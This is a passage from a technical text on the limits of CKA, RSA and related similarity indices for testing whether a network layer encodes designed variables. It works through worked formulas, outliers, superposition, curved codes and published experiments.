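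The formula reduces to √(PR/k) for any layer that holds only independent standardised variables, where PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions that share the layer's variance. CKA then measures how evenly the layer spreads its variance, and it can't distinguish uneven amplitudes from missing variables. For example, if a layer holds all ten variables, but one has six times the variance of each of the others, its participation ratio is 15²/45 = 5. Its CKA is therefore 0.71, the same as for a layer that holds only five of the variables, at equal variance.

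Comparisons between two networks can go even lower, because both sides can be lopsided. *Contravariance Theory* constructs a pair of networks that compute the same function from the same two features. The first has M copies of feature 1 and one copy of feature 2, and the second has the reverse. Each network divides a feature's outgoing weight equally among the copies, so the output doesn't change, and an invertible linear map turns one layer into the other. Their linear CKA is

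2M / (M² + 1)

which is 0.8 for two copies, 0.2 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. Exact linear alignment therefore puts no lower limit on raw CKA. Against a standardised Z with two variables, copying alone can't push the score below 1/√2, since Z weights both variables equally. Unrelated content removes that floor, as the lighting example shows.

### Squared and unsquared variance

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived how much each component contributes to a score. They take a matrix, replace its values along one principal component k with random noise of the same variance, and compare the result with the original. Every other component still matches itself, and with many inputs the noise matches almost nothing. In the eigenvalue form of CKA, the numerator loses the single term λₖ² and the denominator stays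 the same:

CKA ≈ (Σλᵢ² − λₖ²) / Σλᵢ²

They repeat the exercise for normalised Bures similarity (NBS), which is the normalised ‖XᵀZ‖∗ from Procrustes distance. Because NBS doesn't square the singular values, the result is

NBS ≈ (Σλᵢ − λₖ) / Σλᵢ

The loss in CKA therefore grows with the square of the component's variance, while the loss in NBS is proportional to the variance. A third score, angular Procrustes, is 1 − (2/π) arccos(NBS), which responds more strongly to small losses in NBS because the arccosine is steepest near 1. The next table applies the formulas to a matrix with two components after noise replaces the smaller one.

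| Share of variance in the replaced component | Linear CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

On recordings from five experiments with monkeys, Cloos and colleagues found that the measured scores followed these predictions closely.

Deleting a component lowers CKA less than replacing it with noise, because deletion also shrinks the denominator. The CKA after a deletion is the square root of the value above. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) provides a check using synthetic activations in which the variance of the i-th component is proportional to 1/i², so the leading component holds about 61% of the total. Deleting that component lowered CKA with the original to 0.27, and the square-root formula gives 0.28. By the same formula, a copy that kept only the leading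 component would score 0.96, although it would lack all the other directions, which hold 39% of the variance.

Another of Raju's synthetic matrices has 2,000 inputs and 512 units, like the worked case. Its variance profile was chosen to resemble that of a trained network's last hidden layer, and its top 34 components account for 90% of the variance. A copy without the other 478 components would have a linear CKA of 0.9998 with the original.

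The four calculations look less extreme under NBS, but the pattern is the same. The last column averages each variable's own R².

| Layer | Linear CKA | NBS | Average decoding R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps z₁ and loses z₂, with Z = (3z₁, z₂) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Keeps nine of ten equal variables | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Holds z beside an unrelated direction with 9 times its variance | 0.11 | 0.32 | 1 |
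| Holds ten variables, one with 100 times the others' variance | 0.34 | 0.58 | 1 |

Both indices rank the two layers that lost a variable far above the two that lost nothing.

### Building data to order

The formulas describe the loss of one component. Cloos and colleagues studied what a high score requires of a whole dataset. They started with random numbers and adjusted them by gradient descent to raise their score against a real recording. As the score rose, they tested how well a linear classifier could read the experiment's variables from the artificial data.

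In one experiment, a cue told monkeys whether to judge the colour or the motion of moving dots. The cue could be decoded less accurately from artificial data than from the recording, even when the CKA between the two was near 1. As the similarity score rose, the recording's large principal components appeared in the artificial data first, and the small ones appeared at much higher scores under CKA than under angular Procrustes. Ding and colleagues had already found a similar contrast between CKA and Procrustes by deleting principal components from trained networks, including the language model BERT.

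When Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with Gaussian random numbers that had the same variance along each component, the components appeared at almost the same scores as before. The requirements for reaching a given CKA score therefore depend heavily on how variance is distributed across the components of the reference, which in a recovery test is Z. They found no threshold for a good score that held across datasets. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 could be enough for one recording, while another needed more than 0.8.

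Cloos and colleagues also optimised two indices together to see which combinations of scores are possible. On the recording from the colour and motion task, a high angular Procrustes score required a high CKA, but a high CKA was compatible with a much lower angular Procrustes score. They acknowledge that some of these results may reflect the optimiser as well as the indices. That caveat applies to the order in which components appear, but it doesn't weaken the main counterexample, because a dataset with a CKA near 1 and a poorly encoded cue exists however it was found.

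### Easy and hard features in trained networks

These results matter mainly if trained networks give different amounts of variance to the variables they use. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this with features they had designed. They trained a four-layer network on inputs of 32 binary digits to produce two outputs. The first was the value of one digit, an easy, linear feature. The second was whether the sum of four other digits was odd, a hard, nonlinear feature. The remaining 27 digits were noise.

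The two features were statistically independent, and each had its own output. They had the same role in the layer just before the outputs, because a single linear classifier computed each output from that layer. By the end of training, the network made no errors on held-out inputs for either feature, so this layer contained both features in a form the network used.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then measured how much of the layer's variance each feature explained. They used regression to predict the activations from the feature's value, the reverse of decoding. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

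Those shares allow a rough estimate of CKA. If the other 45% of the variance is spread thinly over many directions, the layer's linear CKA with the two standardised features is 0.77. It would be 0.71 if the layer did not represent the hard feature at all. The hard feature therefore adds less than 0.07 to the score, even though the network computes it without error.

Discarding small components has a similar effect. Lampinen and colleagues found that the network still identified the easy feature perfectly with only the layer's top two principal components, but needed at least four to identify the hard feature better than chance. They also confirmed that the network used both features' directions by shifting the activations along each one. Shifts along the easy feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the hard one. Shifts along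 the hard feature's direction reversed only the answers about the hard feature, except when the shift was extremely large.

#### Effects on RSA between networks

In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on many pairs of features, with five random starts per pair, and compared the networks by RSA with Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation. Two networks that computed hard features could score as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. Cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results.

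The 2025 paper also compares networks trained on both features with networks trained on only one. Networks trained on both looked very similar to those trained on the easy feature alone and very different from those trained on the hard feature alone. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look especially similar even to one another.

If easy features dominate every network's representations, two networks can score as similar without sharing any harder features. Lampinen and colleagues raise this as one possible explanation for the alignment that researchers often find between networks and brains. They also offer a more optimistic explanation, that constraints on learning and computation push different systems towards the same representations. A high RSA score is compatible with both explanations, so it isn't enough to show that different learners converge on the same concepts.

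#### Why the easy feature gets more variance

The easy feature explains more variance partly because networks learn it first. They learn it almost at once, and its variance keeps growing long afterwards, particularly while performance on the hard feature is improving fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

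The other main cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. To decide whether exactly one of two digits is 1, it can check that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1. Alternatively, it can check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The two methods produce different intermediate quantities in the layer, and no linear map turns one set into the other. For a linear feature, a linear map can turn any of the simple encodings into any other.

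Lampinen and colleagues counted the variance from every such route by giving each possible pattern of the relevant digits its own label and predicting the activations from all the labels. A large gap between the two features remained when the network had learned them together, but it disappeared, and sometimes reversed slightly, when the network had learned the hard feature first. Learning order and the variety of routes therefore seem to account for most of the gap.

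A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it explains. Features present in 10% of the training inputs explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks computed both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn frequent features earlier because they get more training updates from them. But part of the difference may arise because the rarer feature itself varies less. A binary variable that equals 1 in 10% of cases has a variance of 0.09, against 0.25 for one that equals 1 in 50%, so it explains less variance even if it moves the activations by the same amount.

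The bias towards easy features depends on the network and how it is trained. The gap between easy and hard features was larger in deeper networks, but width made little difference. Networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. In a vision task that involved classifying an object's colour, texture and shape, colour accounted for the most variance in convolutional networks without skip connections between layers. Shape accounted for the most in ResNets, which have such connections, even though colour was the easiest feature for both kinds of network to learn.

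### What rescaling can repair

Standardising Z removes the effect of the designer's units. It lowers the score in the first calculation from 0.994 to 0.71, the correct value for a layer that holds one of two equal variables. But it doesn't change the variances in X, so the scores stay the same in the two calculations where every variable was present.

Whitening X goes further by rotating the activations onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation, so that all directions have variance 1. The layer with one dominant variable then scores 1 instead of 0.34, and the layer with the strong lighting direction scores 0.71 instead of 0.11.

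Those layers have at most ten directions, and all of them carry signal. A layer of 512 units usually has many directions that carry little but noise. Suppose ten directions hold the ten variables with variance 1, and each of the other 502 holds noise with variance 0.0001. Whitening raises the noise from 0.5% of the total variance to 98% and lowers CKA from 1.00 to 0.14, even though every variable remains exactly as decodable as before.

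The drop follows from a general relation. When both matrices are white,

CKA = √(k/p) × R²_CCA

where R²_CCA is the mean squared canonical correlation. Whitening therefore turns CKA into a rescaled CCA, and it brings back CCA's failure on layers as wide as the sample.

Raju reports a related drawback of whitening. Raju splits a layer's units into two random halves, builds a table of distances between inputs from each half, and correlates the two tables. On synthetic activations, whitening lowered this correlation from 0.98 to 0.50, which Raju interprets as amplified noise. But the synthetic data had no separate noise term, so the drop may just mean that the two halves share less structure once the leading directions stop dominating.

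Lampinen and colleagues make the same objection to any measure that ignores variance. In their network with two outputs, at most two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect the behaviour, so an index that weights all dimensions equally would mostly compare dimensions that have no effect on it. Truncating the components before whitening, or penalising large weights, reduces this problem but brings back SVCCA's arbitrary threshold or ridge CCA's penalty.

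Standardising each unit of X is a milder step, but it works only when each variable has its own unit. For example, suppose a and b are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and two units compute 10a + b and 10a − b. The units already have equal variance, so standardising leaves their relative scale unchanged, and a still contributes a hundred times as much variance as b. Standardising also leaves duplicate units in place.

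*Contravariance Theory* proposes a correction that merges redundant units, scales each remaining unit to the same length, and computes CKA from the result, so every distinct unit has equal weight. Under the paper's conditions, two networks with exact linear alignment in adjacent layers then score exactly 1. These conditions include networks without redundant units and a task hard enough to make use of all the nonlinear units. A researcher comparing X with Z can rarely verify these conditions. The correction would also give equal weight to a distinct unit that carries only noise.

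### One variable at a time

Comparing X with each column of Z separately avoids most of these choices. If a layer holds nine of ten equal-variance variables, CKA is 0.33 with each of the nine and 0 with the missing one. You can't tell from the overall score of 0.95 that a variable is missing, or which one it is.

Separate CKA scores still don't measure how well a decoder could read each variable. In the layer with one dominant variable, that variable scores 1.00 and each of the others scores 0.01. With 2,000 inputs and a debiased estimator, 0.01 is clearly above chance, so the researcher could tell that the layer contains some trace of the other variables, but not that it contains perfect copies of them.

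Linear regression does reveal the loss of a variable if each variable gets its own R². Pooling the squared errors of all variables weights them by variance again. In the first calculation, where Z is (3z₁, z₂) and the network has lost z₂, the pooled R² is 0.9. Cloos and colleagues used a pooled R² in their experiments with artificial data, and found that even cross-validated ridge regression could score highly on data that encoded the task's variables poorly.

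Regression amplifies noise too, but only as much as it must to recover the variable. If a unit equals z plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the R² for z is 0.998. If it equals 0.1z plus the same noise, the regression has to scale up the noise along with z, and the R² falls to 0.8. Low variance therefore lowers the R² for a variable only when noise obscures it, whereas CKA gives a low-variance variable less weight even if the layer has no noise.

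### The case for weighting by variance

Kornblith and colleagues defend the weighting by arguing that the scale of directions is consistent across training runs. That argument is persuasive for their own purpose of matching layers between networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

The experiments with easy and hard features partly support this defence. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of the finished layer to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When the features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A feature's variance therefore helps predict what later learning will pick up. Variance also affects robustness. Reversing the network's answers took a much smaller shift in the activations for the hard feature than for the easy one. The 2025 paper accepts that these differences are real and have consequences,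 and that "bias" may be the wrong word for the representation itself. It objects to the inferences researchers draw from variance-based indices.

But the consistency holds only for a fixed training recipe. Training on the hard feature first changed the shares of variance, and so did the choice of optimiser when combined with dropout. The convolutional networks and the ResNets were trained on the same images to predict the same three properties, yet most variance went to colour in one kind of network and to shape in the other. If Z weighted the properties unequally, the two kinds could have quite different CKA scores even if a decoder recovered all three properties equally well from both.

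The share of a layer's variance that a variable accounts for is evidence of how prominently the layer encodes it. A claim of recovery is about whether the activations determine the variable, and weighting directions by variance distorts the evidence for that. A paper can easily report both the variance share and how well the activations determine each variable.

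## Low scores when the information is intact

A layer can contain every designed variable and still have a low CKA with Z because most of its variance is unrelated to them. The score can also be low because a few inputs lie far from the rest, because the layer represents more features than it has units, or because it stores a variable along a curve. In each case, a suitable decoder could still recover the variables, so the low score does not show that the network lost them.

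### Outlying inputs and shifted clusters

Suppose ten units of a layer hold perfect copies of the ten variables, and an eleventh unit outputs zero on all but one of the 2,000 inputs. The layer's linear CKA with Z is 0.50 if the eleventh unit's activation on that input is 105, and 0.07 if it is 300. In both cases, a linear decoder can give the eleventh unit zero weight and recover all ten variables with an R² of 1.

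Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far a change of this kind can lower the score. Take an activation matrix X whose columns have mean zero, and pick a subset S that contains a share ρ of the inputs. Leave the rows in S where they are and move every other row by a distance c in one fixed direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original matrix and the changed one approaches

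ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / mean‖x‖² × √PR(X)

The first factor depends only on the size of the subset, and is 1 if half the rows stay in place and close to 0 if only a few do. In the second factor, m is the average of the rows in S, and mean‖x‖² is the average squared distance of all rows from the overall mean. This ratio is small when the rows in S are scattered around the overall mean, as a random subset would be. PR(X) is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions in X. The formula does not depend on the direction of the shift.

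The result follows from the formula for linear CKA. When c is very large, nearly all the variance of the changed matrix lies along the direction of the shift, and a row's position along that direction depends almost entirely on whether the row was shifted. The limit is therefore the CKA between X and a single column g that marks which rows are in S.

1. Let g be 1 for rows in S and 0 for the others, and subtract its mean, ρ. Its squared length is nρ(1 − ρ).
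2. The numerator of CKA adds up the squared dot products of g with the columns of X. Because those columns have mean zero, the sum is n²ρ²‖m‖².
3. By the definition of the participation ratio, the size of XXᵀ is n × mean‖x‖² / √PR(X).
4. Dividing the numerator by the two sizes gives the formula.

Two matrices can agree exactly on 1,999 of 2,000 rows and still have a CKA score at chance. CKA subtracts the mean, so moving one row has the same effect as keeping it still and moving all the others the opposite way. When only one row moves, the subset S contains a single input and the first factor is 1/(n − 1). If that input started at a typical distance from the mean, the second factor is 1 and the limit is √PR(X)/(n − 1), which is 0.0016 for ten independent variables and 2,000 inputs. This limit is also the average score after shuffling when one matrix has all its variance in a single direction.

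A single outlier must lie very far away to do this. In the opening example, an activation of 105 is 33 times the typical distance of an input from the mean. One extreme activation adds variance equal to its square divided by the sample size n, so the activation needed to reach a given score grows with the square root of n. A larger sample doesn't reduce the effect of a shifted cluster, because the cluster's share of the inputs stays the same.

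Davari and colleagues simulated the cluster case with two cubes in 1,000 dimensions. They drew 10,000 points from a cube with sides of length 1 and another 10,000 from an identical cube centred 1.1 away, so that a flat boundary separated the two sets. They then moved the second set in a random direction. No point moved relative to the others in its own cube, but linear CKA between the original and shifted data quickly fell below 0.2. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11. By direct calculation, a shift of 13, the typical distance between two points in the same cube, lowers the score to 0.18. RBF CKA fell in much the same way at moderate bandwidths. It did not change when the bandwidth was 0.2 times the median distance, because only close neighbours count at that scale.

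They repeated the test on the last hidden layer of a real image classifier, using 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They found flat boundaries that separated the classes' activations with about 91% accuracy, then moved one class's activations away from the others without crossing a boundary. Linear CKA between the original and altered activations fell quickly towards 0, although one linear classifier could still label both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's activations also lowered the score, but only at much larger distances.

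Such a shift could leave the network's output unchanged. If the next layer's weight vectors are all perpendicular to the shift, that layer computes the same values as before.

#### Extreme inputs in trained networks

Davari and colleagues introduced these shifts by hand, but extreme inputs also occur naturally. Researchers who compute CKA between all pairs of layers in a very wide or deep network often find a block of late layers that score as similar to one another. As Davari and colleagues recount, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found in 2022 that a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics cause this block. In this case the extreme inputs raise the score, because the same inputs are extreme in every layer of the block.

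When the comparison is with Z, the effect depends on which variables the designer chose. Positions drawn from a fixed range have no extremes, so a layer with dominant inputs will usually score too low. But contact forces in a log are zero in most frames and large in a few collisions. If the layer also responds strongly to collisions, those few frames can produce most of the agreement, and CKA may be high even if the layer has lost the ordinary variation in the other variables.

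#### Networks retrained to a chosen score

Davari and colleagues also tested how far a network's CKA scores can change while its behaviour stays nearly the same. They started with a trained CIFAR-10 classifier that was 85.9% accurate and computed its CKA map, a grid with the score for every pair of layers. They then trained it further to keep its outputs the same while making the map match a target. Whenever accuracy on validation images fell too far, they gave less weight to matching the target.

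| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Raise the score between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| Raise the scores between all layers | 85.5% |
| Lower the scores between all layers | 85.4% |

They produced networks whose maps resembled a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. On corrupted versions of the images, the networks in the table averaged between 65.5% and 66.0%, compared with 66.0% for the original network. Some changes reduced accuracy more, such as lowering all the scores in a vision transformer, which took it from 88.7% to 85.2%.

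In the network retrained to raise all the scores, a group of points from one class was displaced far from the other points in the last hidden layer. Retraining had produced the kind of shift that the theorem describes, although the objective did not specify it. These experiments used the unbiased estimator of HSIC, so debiasing did not prevent the manipulation.

The maps compare layers of one network with each other, so they don't directly show how much the network's CKA with Z could change. Unchanged accuracy also doesn't prove that every layer kept the same variables, since classification requires only the information that distinguishes the classes. But the experiment undermines any argument that low CKA between two layers means they must differ in content or in usefulness to the network.

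The same study also found misleadingly high scores. Davari and colleagues compared a classifier trained normally, one trained to memorise random labels, and one with random weights. CKA between the networks' early layers was fairly high, but their filters looked completely different, and linear classifiers trained on the activations showed that the features were not equally useful.

Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, and that many applications may never encounter some of these transformations. They urge particular caution when researchers do not know or control how a model was trained, as with downloaded models. Someone who trains a network on a designed environment has that control. But the extreme inputs in the block of similar layers arose in ordinary training, so the check below is still worthwhile.

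#### Finding the responsible inputs

The simplest check is to compute each input's share of the total squared distance from the mean activation. The average share is 1/n, or 0.05% for 2,000 inputs. The outlier in the opening example has a share of 36%. If removing a few inputs with large shares changes the score substantially, the original score mostly reflected those inputs. Removing the outlier raises CKA from 0.50 to 1.

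Debiased CKA is only a partial substitute for this check. When only one input activates a unit, that unit affects only the input's similarity to itself, which debiased CKA leaves out, so debiased CKA would be 1 in the opening example. But if two inputs activate the eleventh unit at 105, their similarity to each other becomes very large and debiased CKA falls to about 0.38.

For shifted clusters, the researcher can compute the score separately within each cluster. If these scores are high but the overall score is low, the two matrices disagree mainly about where the clusters lie. The researcher can also compare nearest neighbours. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) repeated the two-cluster test with several indices. RBF CKA fell as the clusters moved apart, even with a narrower bandwidth. Versions of CKA that use only the similarities between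 each input and its nearest neighbours settled at a higher, constant score.

### More features than units

The worked case has 512 units for ten variables, so every variable could have its own orthogonal direction. A layer with 100 units cannot do this for an environment with 1,000 possible kinds of object. It can instead use superposition, assigning each kind a pattern of activation across all 100 units and adding up the patterns of the objects present.

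*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives what linear CKA and RSA measure in such a layer. Let the k columns of Z be uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1. The layer computes X = ZA, where row j of the k-by-p matrix A is the pattern for feature j. Let G = AAᵀ, which contains the dot product of every pair of patterns. A second network encodes the same features with its own matrix, giving G′.

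1. The similarity matrix of the first network is XXᵀ = ZAAᵀZᵀ = ZGZᵀ. For the second network it is ZG′Zᵀ.
2. The numerator of CKA is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product ZGZᵀZG′Zᵀ. Moving the last factor to the front doesn't change a trace, so this equals the trace of ZᵀZGZᵀZG′.
3. The features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so ZᵀZ is close to n times the identity matrix in a large sample. The numerator is therefore about n² tr(GG′).
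4. The same steps give n² tr(G²) and n² tr(G′²) for the squared sizes of the two similarity matrices, and n² cancels.

CKA ≈ tr(GG′) / √( tr(G²) × tr(G′²) )

The formula no longer contains the features, so the score for two networks that encode exactly the same features depends only on their encoding matrices. RSA has the same limit in the version that Liu and colleagues analyse, which takes the Pearson correlation between the dot products of different inputs.

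#### Scoring a superposed layer against the truth

To compare the layer with Z itself, replace G′ with the identity matrix, since Z gives every feature its own column. The formula becomes

CKA ≈ tr(G) / √( k × tr(G²) )

If the entries of A are independent standard normals, tr(G) is about kp and tr(G²) is about kp(k + p + 1). The score is then about √(p/(p + k + 1)), which is 0.30 for 1,000 features in 100 units. The CKA between two such layers with independent random codes is even lower, about 0.09.

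A better code could raise the score only slightly, because G has at most p nonzero eigenvalues, which limits CKA with Z to √(p/k), or 0.32 here. A layer that keeps 100 of the features, one in each unit, and discards the other 900 reaches that maximum, so it scores slightly higher than the random code for all 1,000.

| Layer | Units | Features encoded | Linear CKA with all 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
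| One feature per unit | 100 | 100 | 0.32 |
| Random code | 100 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| Random code | 400 | 500 | 0.47 |

The last row of the table shows the same problem on a larger scale. A wide layer that has lost half the features scores well above a narrow layer that encodes them all.

Liu and colleagues found such a rank inversion between pairs of simulated networks. Each network encoded 1,000 features, and the two in a pair shared 70% to 100% of them. Some pairs with partial overlap scored higher than pairs with full overlap because their second network had more units. The formula reproduces this effect for random codes. It gives about 0.20 for networks of 450 and 150 units that share all 1,000 features, and about 0.22 for two 450-unit networks that share only 700.

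#### When the features are recoverable

A linear decoder also scores low. Linear regression from 100 units can reproduce at most 100 of the 1,000 independent directions in Z, so the average R² is at most 0.1. Recovery has to rely on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are present in any one input. Each input then gives 100 activations and 1,000 unknowns, but nearly all the unknowns are zero, and usually only one small set of features can have produced those activations.

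Compressed sensing theory specifies when a layer can encode more features than it has units. If at most s of k features are nonzero, a random code needs on the order of s × ln(k/s) units. Ignoring the constant factor, which Liu and colleagues note is not known in general, 100 units could encode 1,000 features if no more than about 28 were active at once. The claim that the information is intact therefore depends on the environment. It is reasonable for kinds of object that appear in few scenes, but not for 1,000 positions and velocities that all vary in every frame. If the features are not sparse enough, the layer has lost information and a low score is appropriate.

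Liu and colleagues tested feature recovery with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents activations as a combination of a few features from a larger learned set. They first built pairs of systems that encoded the same 1,024 features, with 32 or 64 active at a time, and trained each system together with a decoder that had access to the true features. As they reduced the number of units, linear regression from one system's activations to the other's became less accurate. Regression from the recovered features stayed close to an R² of 1 until there were too few units for compressed sensing. Autoencoders trained only on the activations recovered most of the lost alignment but not all of it.

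They also compared layers of two pretrained vision models, DINO and CLIP. For most pairs of layers, one model's latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence for superposition because they trained the autoencoders jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's latents. The latents could therefore predict better because they were trained for that task and had a nonlinear step that the raw regression lacked.

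Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, studied a stricter score that matches individual units between networks. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature and its best match mixes three features equally, their correlation is 1/√3, or 0.58. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks, with different random starting weights, to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 units. The networks arranged their shared features differently, and almost every unit's best match had a correlation below 0.5.

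Replacing the units with the latents of sparse autoencoders raised the matching score sharply for networks with 16 or 32 units but lowered it for networks with 8. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two 8-unit networks had few features in common. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the latents lowered the score in a middle layer and raised it in a late layer. Linear regression usually predicted one network's units better from the other network's latents than from the other network's units. Predicting latents from latents usually worked worse, which Longon and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate across two imperfect autoencoders.

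A higher score after using an autoencoder does not prove that superposition had hidden a match. Autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that theirs might construct new representations instead of disentangling old ones. Liu and colleagues assume in their theory that features are uncorrelated and that encoding matrices differ between networks. But they note that some feature detectors in the visual system are strikingly similar across individuals and even species, which suggests that encodings are not always arbitrary.

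#### Telling superposition from loss

A researcher with a designed environment can avoid much of this uncertainty because Z is available. A useful first step is to compute the ceiling on CKA, √(p/k). If there are more features than units, a low CKA is unavoidable, and the score is weak evidence of how many features the layer encodes.

The next step is to compute linear R² for each feature separately. The two 100-unit layers in the table both average 0.1. In the layer with one feature per unit, 100 features have an R² of 1 and the rest have 0, whereas in the random code nearly every feature has an R² between 0.06 and 0.14. Superposition would produce uniformly low values like these, but noise could too.

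A sparse decoder can distinguish a layer that lacks the known variables, Z, from one that stores them in superposition. The researcher trains the decoder to predict Z from the activations, allowing only a few nonzero features per input, then scores it on held-out inputs. If it recovers features that linear regression misses, the layer contains them in superposition. The researcher should also train the same decoder on an untrained network's activations, since a flexible decoder may compute some features itself.

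### Variables stored along a curve

Even with many units and no outliers, a layer can encode a variable in a form not proportional to the designer's column. The next table gives three examples, each with a large sample of a single variable spread evenly over its range (on a logarithmic scale for mass).

| Column of Z | What the layer holds | Linear CKA | Linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object's angle, from −180° to 180° | the angle's sine and cosine | 0.43 | 0.61 |
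| An object's mass, from 1 gram to 1 kilogram | the logarithm of the mass | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| A position on a line | 100 units, each active in its own hundredth of the line | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The sine and cosine determine the angle. They describe orientation better than the designer's column does, because −179° and 179° are almost the same orientation but are at opposite ends of the column's range. CKA is low because, over this range, the cosine is uncorrelated with the angle and the sine is only partly correlated with it. Replacing the column of Z with the angle's sine and cosine raises both scores to 1.

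The size of the error depends on the range of masses. If they run from 1 milligram to 1 kilogram, CKA and R² both fall to 0.37, even though each mass can still be recovered exactly from its logarithm.

A linear decoder can read position almost perfectly from the position code by giving each unit a weight equal to the centre of its interval. But CKA between the code and position is only about 1/√99, or 0.10, because the code spreads its variance equally over 99 directions and places any two inputs in different intervals equally far apart.

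Islam and colleagues give an example in which such a code produces the wrong ranking. They compared 1,000 points on a Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet, with matching points on an S-shaped curve. The two shapes have the same underlying order, since each can be unrolled without tearing. RBF CKA with the bandwidth at the median distance gave this pair a low score and gave higher scores to distorted versions of the S in which separate parts of the curve overlapped and the order was lost. The score peaked at the correct match when they used a narrower bandwidth or only nearest neighbours.

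#### The same order of distances, a different CKA

The position code distorts distances so that they level off. Shi and colleagues analysed the general case, in which the distances in one representation are an increasing function of the distances in the other. Sorting pairs of inputs by distance then gives the same order in both representations, so every input has the same nearest neighbours and RSA with Spearman correlation is exactly 1.

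For inputs scaled to length one, they construct a family of such distortions. A squared distance D becomes

2 − 2 exp(−βD/2)

where β controls how quickly the distances level off. When β is close to 0, the new distances are nearly proportional to the old ones, and CKA is close to 1. When β is very large, the similarity between any two different inputs approaches 0, and the similarity matrix approaches the identity matrix. The score then approaches √(PR/(n − 1)), where PR is the participation ratio of the original representation.

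With 2,000 inputs spread evenly over ten dimensions, that limit is 0.07. At β = 5, well before the limit, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.84 and 1.99, and CKA in a large sample is about 0.69. The limit matters little in practice because the order of the distances there depends on tiny differences that any noise would erase. Moderate values of β are more relevant because the order can survive noise even when CKA is well below 1.

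Training could produce such distortions. In an idealised model of contrastive learning, where a network learns which inputs belong together, Shi and colleagues prove that two standard training objectives produce representations that rank the distances between inputs in the same order but assign them different values. With unlimited data, CKA between the two representations converges to a value below 1.

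Their experiments on real networks give much less support to this explanation. When they trained image networks with the two objectives on 500,000 images, even the nearest neighbours differed in all 64 pairs. They also compared distances in 136 pairs of pretrained vision and language models. Fitting any increasing curve instead of a straight line typically explained at most about another 0.1% of the discrepancy between the two sets of distances. Low CKA between those models therefore reflects differences in which inputs they represent as similar, beyond a difference in how distances are scaled.

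That result may not carry over to a comparison with designed variables. Each of those 136 pairs consisted of two trained networks, and nothing in training encourages a network to store mass in grams or an angle in degrees, as Z might.

#### Testing for a curved code

The straight-line test also works with Z. The researcher computes the distances between pairs of inputs in X and in Z, then predicts the X distances from the Z distances twice, first with a straight line and then with the best-fitting curve that never decreases (an isotonic regression). If the curve fits much better than the line, distorted distances account for part of the low CKA.

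Shi and colleagues also show how to separate this distortion from random disagreement. If the disagreement has variance σ² and the distorted distances have variance ς² after centring, then in a large sample

CKA ≈ CKA from the distortion alone / √(1 + σ²/ς²)

For example, if the distortion alone would give a CKA of 0.8 and σ² is a quarter of ς², the observed score would be about 0.72. Most of the shortfall from 1 would come from the distortion.

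For some codes, no increasing curve relates the layer's distances to the differences between recorded values. If a layer encodes an angle as its sine and cosine, the distance between two inputs grows until their recorded angles differ by 180°, then shrinks as the difference approaches 360°. Comparing nearest neighbours works better. With 2,000 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours of each input in the sine and cosine code are over 99% the same as in the column of angles, because only inputs near the ends of the range change neighbours. The overlap is also above 99% for mass and its logarithm.

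Neighbour overlap can also be low when the variable is present, because unrelated content in the layer, such as lighting, changes which inputs are neighbours. The overlap also depends on sample size. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of images from 256 to 16,384 and kept the number of neighbours at ten, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Increasing the number of neighbours in proportion to the sample made the scores much more stable.

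If a nonlinear decoder predicts a variable much better than a linear one on held-out inputs, plotting the activations against that variable may help the researcher find a better way to code it, for example as a sine and cosine or as a logarithm. The researcher can then replace the variable's column in Z with the recoded version and recompute the index. Trying many recodings and keeping the best would inflate the score, so the researcher should choose the recoding on one part of the inputs and compute the final score on the rest.

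## Do the scores track what networks can do?

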